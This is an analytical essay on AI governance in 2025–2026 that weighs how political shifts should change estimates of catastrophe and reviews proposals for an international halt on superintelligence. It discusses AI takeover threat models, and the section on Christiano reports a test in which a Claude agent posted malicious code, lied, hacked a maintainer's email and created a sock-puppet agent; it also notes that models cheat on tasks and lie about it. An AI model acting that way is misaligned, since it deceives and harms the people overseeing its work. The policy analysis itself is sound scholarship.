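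That account was accurate in June, when the government was worried about hackers, but it fits the autumn less well. The Accord mentions alignment, the task force has asked for a report on model control, and federal agencies have defined what it means for an agent to escape its operator's limits, a case that involves no attacker. Loss of control, which had disappeared from American policy in 2025, returned as a security issue, and policy now addresses it more broadly.

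American officials became interested again in the dangers of frontier models and showed that they would interfere with a company when frightened, but they did not return to the idea of general, binding rules. Trump postponed a voluntary order for fear of losing the lead in AI, disclaimed any licensing power in the version he signed, and told companies in September to police themselves. Many researchers had hoped for a regulator who would treat every developer alike, and they got officials who could be very forceful for two weeks and then stop. This is better than indifference, but it is much harder for developers to plan around than uniform rules, and easier for well-connected ones to escape.

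The November elections could change that. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. Two days after the vote, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). WilmerHale expects more investigations of AI companies from January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) thinks members want heavy regulation but that Trump's veto will push them towards lighter regulation, which Londoño would prefer.

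A light law could still matter if it made the Accord's outside audits compulsory. The leading developers have already accepted the audits in principle and Trump has personally endorsed them, so either would find it awkward to object. The task force must make a recommendation by 12 February.

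## How much the 2025 turn should raise estimates of risk

Many safety researchers became more pessimistic in 2025 because of an argument that few of them wrote out. Governments have turned from safety to competitiveness, so they will not restrain frontier developers. Without restraint, developers will take greater risks, so a catastrophe is more likely than it seemed in 2024. Each step is at least partly right, but the argument doesn't establish how much the risk has risen. Someone who accepts all of it may still have reason to raise their estimate by only a few percentage points.

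### The argument step by step

The turn is evidence that governments will not restrain developers, but far from proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the turn would be if governments were never going to act than if they eventually were. Governments often neglect a danger for years before they regulate it. A government that will impose strict rules in 2029, after a frightening accident, could easily have spent 2025 talking about winning the AI race.

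AI development could also be restrained without a general law. In a podcast summarized by Tom Reed, one guest estimated that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a partial example, since a handful of officials did it in one afternoon. This kind of restraint is easier to get than a law but also easier to lose, because a group that small can change its mind quickly.

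The next step in the argument, that developers take greater risks when governments don't restrain them, has better support. The race models predict it, and Anthropic cited the political climate when it loosened its safety policy. But how much risk the 2025 turn added depends on what governments would otherwise have required. Biden's reporting rules would have let a company release the same models after filing the required reports, whereas a strict licensing law could have blocked their release.

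Developers might also hold back without being told to, as Fudenberg and Koh's model allows when both firms fear ruin. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment was not keeping pace with what models can do and that developers would have to cooperate and slow down, according to *AI 185 preference cascade*. But his warning is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI released its powerful GPT-6 Astra model at about the same time.

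The size of the last step, from greater risks to a likelier catastrophe, depends on how much care helps. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop would want to eliminate humanity. He puts it at 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, and at 20% with their current level of effort.

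If he is right, companies have already removed 30 points of risk, mostly without governments requiring it. That weakens the pessimist's argument, although competition could gradually reduce the extra effort. Alexander also estimates that the risk of disaster would be 20 points lower with an excellent alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. Strong government restraint might reduce risk by roughly that much.

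In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky gave humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grew in size or influence. That leaves room for a large chance of disaster, but it counts against treating the loss of political support as hopeless.

### An illustrative calculation

The starting numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. They are not estimates of the real risk.

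Suppose that in 2024 a hopeful researcher thought there was a 50% chance that governments would effectively restrain developers in time. She put the chance of catastrophe at 10% with restraint and 40% without it. Her overall estimate would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

She thinks the 2025 turn had a 30% chance of happening if restraint was coming and a 70% chance if it wasn't. Of 1,000 possible futures as she saw them in 2024, restraint was coming in 500, and 150 of those included the turn. It wasn't coming in the other 500, and 350 of those included the turn. She now knows she is in one of the 500 futures with a turn, and restraint is coming in only 150 of these, or 30%. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe becomes 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%.

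A sceptic agrees with her about everything except the chance of restraint, which he put at only 5% in 2024, so his estimate of catastrophe was 38.5%. After the turn, his chance of restraint falls to about 2% and his estimate rises to about 39.3%. He was more worried than she was all along, but the turn barely changed his estimate because he had expected it.

In 2026 American officials blocked one model, delayed another and got the leading companies to promise outside audits. Suppose such events are twice as likely when restraint is coming as when it isn't. The hopeful researcher's odds on restraint would then double from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%, and her estimate of catastrophe would fall back to about 26%.

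| | Hopeful researcher: restraint | Hopeful researcher: catastrophe | Sceptic: restraint | Sceptic: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 38.5% |
| After the turn of 2025 | 30% | 31% | 2% | 39.3% |
| After the events of 2026 | 46% | 26% | 4% | 38.7% |

The rise in risk equals the fall in the chance of restraint multiplied by how much restraint would lower the risk. For the hopeful researcher, a 20-point fall times a 30-point difference gives a rise of 6 points. With Alexander's 20-point difference, the rise would be 4 points.

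Even if the turn had convinced her that governments would never act, her estimate could not have risen above 40%. Anyone with views like hers whose estimate went from 25% to 60% in 2025 must have changed their mind about something other than governments, such as how fast AI was improving.

The two-to-one weight for 2026 is the most doubtful number. It is reasonable if "effective restraint" includes officials stepping in when frightened. If the term means a rule that binds every leading developer, the evidence is weaker, because Trump disclaimed any licensing power. With a weight of 1.2 to one, the hopeful researcher's estimate of the chance of restraint would recover only to 34%, and her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be about 30%, barely below its peak.

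### What the calculation leaves out

**Several events can share one cause.** The hopeful researcher treated the turn as a single piece of evidence. If she had counted the repeal of Biden's order, the Paris summit, the renamed institutes and the attack on state laws separately, each with the same weight of 70 to 30, her estimate of the chance of restraint would have dropped to about 3% and that of catastrophe would have risen to 39%.

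Counting the four events as separate evidence would be a mistake, because Trump's election contributed to all of them. Someone who already knew the election result should have been much less surprised by the repeal than someone who didn't. Britain's decision to delay its bill is somewhat more independent, since a Labour government made it, but ministers were partly following Washington. The same caution applies to good news. Alarm about what Mythos could do prompted much of what American officials did in 2026, so those actions aren't separate evidence either.

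Some possible causes of the turn would last longer than others. If it happened mainly because of who held office, it is strong evidence about government policy over the next two years but weak evidence about the 2030s. If it happened because governments depend on AI investment, it is a bad sign for the 2030s too. How much this difference matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives.

Suppose the chance of restraint is 5% if dangerous AI arrives before Trump's term ends in January 2029 and 45% if it arrives later. Someone who thinks the earlier arrival has a one-third chance should put the chance of restraint at about 32%, and someone who thinks it has an 80% chance should put it at 13%. With the same risks as before, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 30.5% and 36% respectively. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon should therefore be almost as worried by a reversible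 loss of restraint as by a permanent one.

Informed people disagree widely about the date. Alexander gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance by 2034. He expects it to take about ten more years before humans would be unable to stop an AI that turned on them, which leaves time for several elections.

**Governments can't easily recover lost years.** The hopeful researcher's estimate nearly returned to its old level because the calculation assumes that restraint beginning in 2027 reduces risk as much as restraint that has been building since 2024. Regulators would probably be better at their jobs if they had spent those years reading developers' reports. If late restraint leaves the risk at 15% instead of 10%, her estimate after 2026 is about 28%, not 26%. About three points of the original increase would then remain, even though her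 hopes for restraint had almost recovered.

**Restraint can do harm.** Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, opposes laws that forbid particular ways of training a model. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he argues that governments are too slow to undo a bad requirement and that whatever developers invent to get around a ban will probably be worse than the method it replaces. He would prefer to make developers strictly liable when their AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. This lets developers, who understand the methods, choose among them, but liability is a poor deterrent against a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

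A government could also restrain companies by taking over the technology. Alexander thinks that even if AIs don't eliminate humanity, there is a further 30% chance that something else permanently limits its future, such as an AI that serves an abhorrent regime. He finds a seizure of power by a government more plausible than one by a company. If the restraint that the turn made less likely would have left the risk at 35% instead of 10%, the turn should raise the hopeful researcher's estimate by only one point. If it would have left the risk at 45%, the turn should slightly lower her estimate.

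### Political and technical pessimism

A researcher can be pessimistic about governments, alignment, or both. The 2025 turn, including Vance's speech in Paris, is evidence only about governments. Politics can affect how much time and money people spend on alignment, but not how difficult the problem is.

In the calculation, the chance of restraint depends on politics, while the risks with and without restraint depend largely on a person's views about alignment. People who disagree about alignment should therefore react differently to the same political news. This table, also with invented numbers, shows three people with different views who all lower their estimate of the chance of restraint from 50% to 30%.

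| View of alignment | Risk with restraint | Risk without | Estimate before the turn | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 1% | 5% | 3% | 3.8% |
| Hard, but time and care help a lot | 10% | 40% | 25% | 31% |
| So hard that ordinary care barely helps | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

The turn matters most to people who think alignment is hard but that extra time would help a lot. People who think alignment is easy don't see much need for government action, and people who think it is nearly hopeless don't expect ordinary regulation to be enough.

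David Dalrymple, who until recently ran a £59 million British research programme on safeguards for AI, holds a view close to the one in the first row. In Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says that a general slowdown is no longer possible, largely because China has set out to make advanced chips without foreign equipment. Yet his estimate of doom has fallen from above 70% in 2022 to under 5%. He thinks that models pick up a broad sense of good and bad from human writing, that the right training strengthens it, and that companies have reason to get this right because badly behaved products don't sell. He expects some AIs to go rogue and well-behaved AIs to cooperate against them.

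His case shows that someone can give up on politics restraining AI and still be an optimist, but his evidence is weak. Much of it comes from his own conversations with models, and he admits he can't pass it on to others. He thought Fable 5 was back on the right track after two disappointing models, but its sister model, Mythos 5, carried out the attack that Britain's safety institute later examined. One incident in a hacking test doesn't refute his theory, but it should count against it.

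### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano is an example of the opposite combination, since he is very concerned, mainly on technical grounds. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, and later ran AI safety work at the American testing centre. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit side. He said then that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

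In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*).

In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path at about one in three (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

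His main reason is that AI increasingly does the work of AI research. Each generation of models could help build a better one, leading to rapid improvement, and developers might lose control. He also doubts that the available methods would keep such systems under control. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working on superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will find a solution along the way.

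The difficulty comes partly from training, in which companies reward a model for answers that score well rather than for wanting what its users want. As an example of what can follow, Christiano described the British test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that when a human maintainer got in its way, the agent lied, hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code. A more capable system that behaved the same way would be much harder to catch.

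The evidence that recently changed Christiano's mind was also technical. He pointed to findings by METR and to the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano*, he had put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Apart from the dates, his picture is close to one he might have given in 2016, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. That was years before both the Bletchley summit and governments' 2025 turn away from safety.

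His argument does involve politics. He told Patel that governance was probably not mature enough for people to notice when things were going wrong and respond, and he hopes governments will slow development. But he also said that the risk stays "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses (Wilkins 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). If, for illustration, such responses would cut his estimate from 50% to 35%, a 20-point fall in their likelihood would add 3 points to it, a small part of the total.

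His most urgent proposal doesn't depend on a law either, though governments could help with the security it requires. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months, perhaps as long as a year. He argues that a company with poor security can't safely slow down later, because an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. He believes a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, though he admitted to Patel that few people share his view.

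Wilkins objects that Christiano undermines his own warning by sitting on the board of a company that builds these systems. That is a fair question about his choices, but it matters little to whether he is right, and a worried person might well want a seat on the board's safety committee. A stronger objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to train on because computers can check proofs, so AI may be improving faster at mathematics than at running a company or outwitting a government. Christiano's estimate also depends on how quickly AI research speeds itself up, which nobody has observed at full scale.

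Someone persuaded by Christiano should watch for different news than someone whose worry began with the Paris summit. A better way to check what a model is trying to do would reassure the first person more than a change of president would. A strict law would help mainly if it gave researchers more time and they used it to find a method that works.

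## The case for an international halt

Some researchers responded to governments' failure to pass modest AI rules by calling for a much stronger measure, an international halt. States would agree to stop building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and check that the others had stopped too. MIRI adopted this goal in 2024. Since then, supporters of a halt or something close to it have drafted a treaty, gathered more than 50,000 signatures on a statement, introduced a bill in Congress and filed a lawsuit.

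### Why ask for more after getting less

The argument has four premises:

1. Partial rules leave the race running.
2. Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and a company may build it before anybody does.
3. Only a halt that binds every capable state removes the pressure to race.
4. The public will support a stark demand more readily than a set of technical rules.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that partial measures against superintelligence would do little good, because a single developer could kill everyone by building it anywhere on Earth. With most other dangers, partial measures help somewhat, as when stopping one coal plant makes the world warm a little less. On his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would only postpone the disaster slightly, and if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him.

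A country that pauses AI development alone gives its competitors time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries continued, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

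Companies can't easily solve the problem among themselves either, partly because of competition law. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI down, at the expense of their paying subscribers.

Safety researchers disagree most about the claim that no safe method is ready. Scher and his co-authors, who work at MIRI, point out that developers still can't prevent much simpler failures. Users can talk models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie about it. Many researchers hope that AI systems will soon do the alignment research themselves. The MIRI researchers reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that systems good enough may not be trustworthy. They admit the plan might work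 but call it an irresponsible gamble. Someone with Dalrymple's optimism about alignment can reject the claim that no safe method is ready and see little reason for a halt.

An international halt is meant to solve the assurance problem between the United States and China. Each country could hold back without trusting the other, because its own inspectors could see what the other was doing.

The evidence on public support for a stark demand is mixed. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises people worried about extinction not to talk about jobs or data centres' water use instead, because people are good at noticing insincerity. ControlAI's success with British lawmakers fits this advice. But in the Social Change Lab's experiment, reading about extinction made people much less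 willing to act than reading about environmental harm or job losses did.

### When the larger demand is the better bet

Whether it makes sense to ask for a halt depends partly on how hard a person thinks alignment is. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher thinks ordinary rules would cut the risk of catastrophe only from 95% to 80%, while a halt would cut it to 20%. In 2024 she gave the rules a 50% chance of passing and a halt a 5% chance. The expected reduction in risk was then 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 percentage points for the rules and 0.05 × 75 = 3.75 for the halt.

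After the turn of 2025, she lowers the chance of the rules to 20%. They now reduce the expected risk by only 3 points, so the halt is the better goal to campaign for, although it is still very unlikely. Another researcher thinks rules would cut the risk from 40% to 10% and a halt would cut it to 5%. By his estimates, the rules still reduce the expected risk by 6 points and the halt by 1.75, so he keeps asking for rules.

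The first researcher's switch assumes that the 2025 turn left the chance of a halt at 5%. If the politics that made the rules less likely also cut that chance to 2%, the halt would be worth 1.5 points and she should stay with the rules. Anyone who switches from modest rules to a halt because of 2025 therefore needs a reason to think that political support for a halt would come from a different source. Supporters usually point to fear of extinction, which has so far done little to build support for reporting rules but might do more for a halt.

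### MIRI's draft agreement

In May 2025, MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rated an international halt low on the risks of losing control, misuse and war, and medium on the risk of locking in a bad regime. They rated a US government project to win the race high on every risk except misuse. They rated continued light regulation high on loss of control and misuse, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI high on war. These ratings are their own judgments and depend heavily on their belief that misaligned superintelligence is the default outcome. They also predicted that light regulation would not last, because governments would step in as AI became strategically important. American officials did step in briefly in June 2026.

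That November, Scher and his co-authors published a draft agreement. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the new one covered how a halt would work in much more detail. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which other powerful states could join.

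The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller ones freely.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years at their theoretical top speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. At first, inspectors would have continuous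 physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether their owners were training a new model or running an old one.

Limits on computing power become less effective as methods improve. Scher and his co-authors use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 10²⁶ today. A single invention can also bring as much improvement as several ordinary advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The agreement would therefore ban research that advances general AI or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher's team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could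 check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

The coalition would control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it. If a state broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the state's AI project. The halt would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. The conditions for ending it might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broad agreement among experts that the methods work.

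The proposal acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist, and suggests starting with measures that build confidence and openness, as arms control usually has. It says the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. By its estimate of how quickly methods improve, a year's delay has already made the limit about three times looser.

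### A statement and a slowdown

The Future of Life Institute launched the best-known public call for a halt on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories ask governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the early signatories.

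The statement is only one sentence long, which helped so many different people to agree on it, but they did not all interpret it the same way. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had asked for in 2023. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement also includes no method for deciding when scientists have reached a consensus or for enforcing the prohibition until then.

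*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a long story about how governments could slow AI down. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

Governments would license data centres and let the other side's auditors inspect them. Auditors would also work in the chip factories. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, and that the United States could then account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. Developers would be barred from letting AI improve itself very quickly. They would also have to publish their training methods, so that rivals had less to gain from racing for secret ones and outsiders could spot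 dangerous practices.

If the deal broke down, each country could use kill switches to destroy the computing power the other had built since signing it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This would work like nuclear deterrence, with data centres as the targets instead of cities.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Superintelligence statement | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
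|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence, everywhere | Development of superintelligence | Pace of frontier AI, which continues under supervision |
| Trigger | Enough alarm in Washington and Beijing, with monitoring built up in stages | None, it asks for a prohibition now | A US–China deal before superintelligence arrives |
| Duration | Until alignment is solved, possibly decades | Until scientists and the public are satisfied | Until about 2040 |
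| Enforcement | Inspections, export controls, sanctions, then disruption | Not specified | Mutual inspection and the threat to destroy chips |

Of the two detailed plans, only MIRI's draft is a halt. It would also ban much of the research that Plan A would make public. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that publishing everything would help somebody discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the story's six authors, replied that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared, and he thinks Plan S, a harsher alternative that the authors include, might be better than Plan A.

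### Why states that failed at small rules might manage a large one

Governments that would not finalise a reporting rule seem unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres. Yudkowsky answers this with the history of nuclear weapons. In 1945, many people expected that every country would get the bomb and that somebody would eventually use it. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but helped build a system to limit proliferation, because neither country's leaders expected to do well out of a nuclear war.

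The comparison offers some hope, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968 and let the countries that already had the bomb keep it. An AI halt would require the two leading countries to give up something they are competing to build. The leaders who negotiated that treaty had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the case for AI extinction rests on argument and much smaller incidents.

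Fear can make governments act faster than they usually do, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, so an international halt could come suddenly. But that suspension lasted 18 days, and a halt might have to last decades, through several changes of government in Washington.

China might also see no need for a deal. *Plan A* assumes that China would want one because it was falling behind. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, so its leaders may not expect to lose. One *Plan A* author conceded the point but replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

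### Hidden chips and hidden research

A treaty that relies on counting chips has one advantage over most arms control, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips from a handful of factories. But inspectors could still miss a lot. If a country had the equivalent of two million H100s and inspectors missed 1.5% of them, 30,000 would stay hidden. At their theoretical top speed, those could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than ten hours.

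Hidden data centres might be tolerable under Plan A, because the licensed ones would be much larger and would stay ahead. Under MIRI's halt, nobody would have that lead, so a small secret project could become the most advanced in the world. This is why Scher and colleagues want to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on hardware, because an idea can fit in a notebook. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Inspectors under MIRI's proposed agreement could at least examine the training runs it allowed and check them for unfamiliar methods.

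### Who would hold the power

A halt would give governments new powers to track researchers, inspect data centres and decide what people may study. The MIRI researchers admit that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence would probably be worse, because if it did obey its makers, between one and ten people might control it. Citizens can also limit inspectors' powers by law, although this gives little protection in a country where the courts do what the government wants.

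The critic of *Plan A* also worries that it would let governments read almost anything people ask an AI. *Plan A* expects nearly everything in the economy to pass through AI systems, and it would let governments inspect the data centres where those systems run. It sets aside some computing power for services that keep no record of users' requests, but it guarantees only 100,000 H100s' worth worldwide, compared with up to 100 billion without that protection. One author replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except Plan S, and that Plan A would still work with much more private computing.

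The same critic found no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while people use them. American regulators think it is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the president calls Xi and the two men shout and bargain until they agree to ban it. It is hard to see why either country would let the other hold a kill switch over its economy on those terms. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but no instrument would show that a rival's AI had become too dangerous, so a leader might destroy the other side's data centres by mistake or for an unrelated reason. The authors considered adding more structure and decided against it, though they said they would accept a better design.

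### What the world would lose

MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models and exempt specialised AI such as self-driving cars. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the October statement, said the world doesn't need superintelligence to get most of AI's benefits. That may be too optimistic, because a general system that reasons better than any scientist might find treatments that specialised tools would miss.

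MIRI's paper argues that even a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable. In a population of 8 billion, that is 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a halt that removed the 10% risk would, by a rough calculation, be worth up to about 13 years of delay. If the risk were 50%, it would be worth more than 60 years.

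A halt lasting decades therefore needs a better justification than a 10% risk to people alive today. The justification could be a higher estimate of the risk, concern for later generations who would never be born, or doubt that superintelligence would cure nearly everything. This also suggests why *Plan A*, which aims for about ten years, might appeal to people who find MIRI's proposal excessive.

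### Whether gradual rules lead to the same place

Some people who share the worry would rather start with smaller steps. They can point out that a halt needs chip tracking, inspectors who understand AI and some trust between Washington and Beijing, all of which governments could build for other reasons. MIRI's own stages begin in much the same way. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would fit the first stage.

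For the next few years, the two approaches might therefore recommend many of the same policies, but they differ about what to tell the public and when to stop. Scher and his co-authors don't want to wait for clear signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would take much more intrusive inspection. A gradualist can answer that governments rarely accept strict limits before they have practised with weaker ones. Both points seem right, and how much weight each deserves depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

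### Lawmakers, polls and the case for politics

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved. Sanders and Casar call dissolution the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would commit the United States to seeking agreements that ban superintelligence everywhere.

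The sponsors define superintelligence to include a system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That threshold is much lower than MIRI's, and a court might decide that some current models already meet it. Because of the penalties, this vagueness is a serious flaw.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. It faced long odds in a Republican Congress, and even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". The new Democratic majority improves the chance of a hearing, though few Democrats have gone as far as Sanders.

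The international reception was similar. On the day the senator introduced his bill, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for safeguards against losing control of AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make a single set of global safety standards central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global bodies. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. Neither Amodei nor Altman asked for a halt, and common testing standards would be much closer to what governments had already discussed at Seoul.

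American opinion looks more favourable. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark claimed from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since people who dislike the lack of regulation, or have no opinion, may still want their country to get there first. The pollsters worked for a group campaigning for the ban, and respondents to the superintelligence question did not have to choose between a halt and losing to China.

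Yudkowsky believes such opinions can make people safer only if they lead to laws. He proposes gathering the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. When some American politicians asked him about a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country, and they later added limits on chip exports. He accepts that states might have to enforce a treaty with a conventional airstrike on a secret data centre, and wants them to say so clearly beforehand so that a misunderstanding doesn't start a war. He rejects violence by individuals as wrong, and also as useless because another company would buy the chips.

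*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply from April 2026, accepts the aim but questions how such a law would pass. Most Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, and Congress still hasn't legalised it. The writer concludes that politicians won't act on AI until the issue threatens their seats, and wants supporters to back Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, for president. A reader objected that a modest chance of persuading a likely winner could be worth more than a tiny chance of electing an ally. The writer replied that people could do both, and that politicians won't listen until they see that voters care.

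In the midterms, voters' anger about data centres got politicians' attention, which supports the first half of this argument, but human extinction from AI was hardly an issue. Others want to build public pressure outside elections. In *A political movement will save us from extinction*, the founder of Sapiens First, a new campaign group, draws on experience in the animal rights movement to argue that preventing extinction needs a movement too.

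### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, which Congress had not done. Seven weeks earlier, the Alliance had refused to endorse the Sanders ban.

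The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop unlawful practices. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include letting AI improve itself and developing superintelligence. To show that they were harmed themselves, the plaintiffs say they had to divert money and staff from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of harm in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association.

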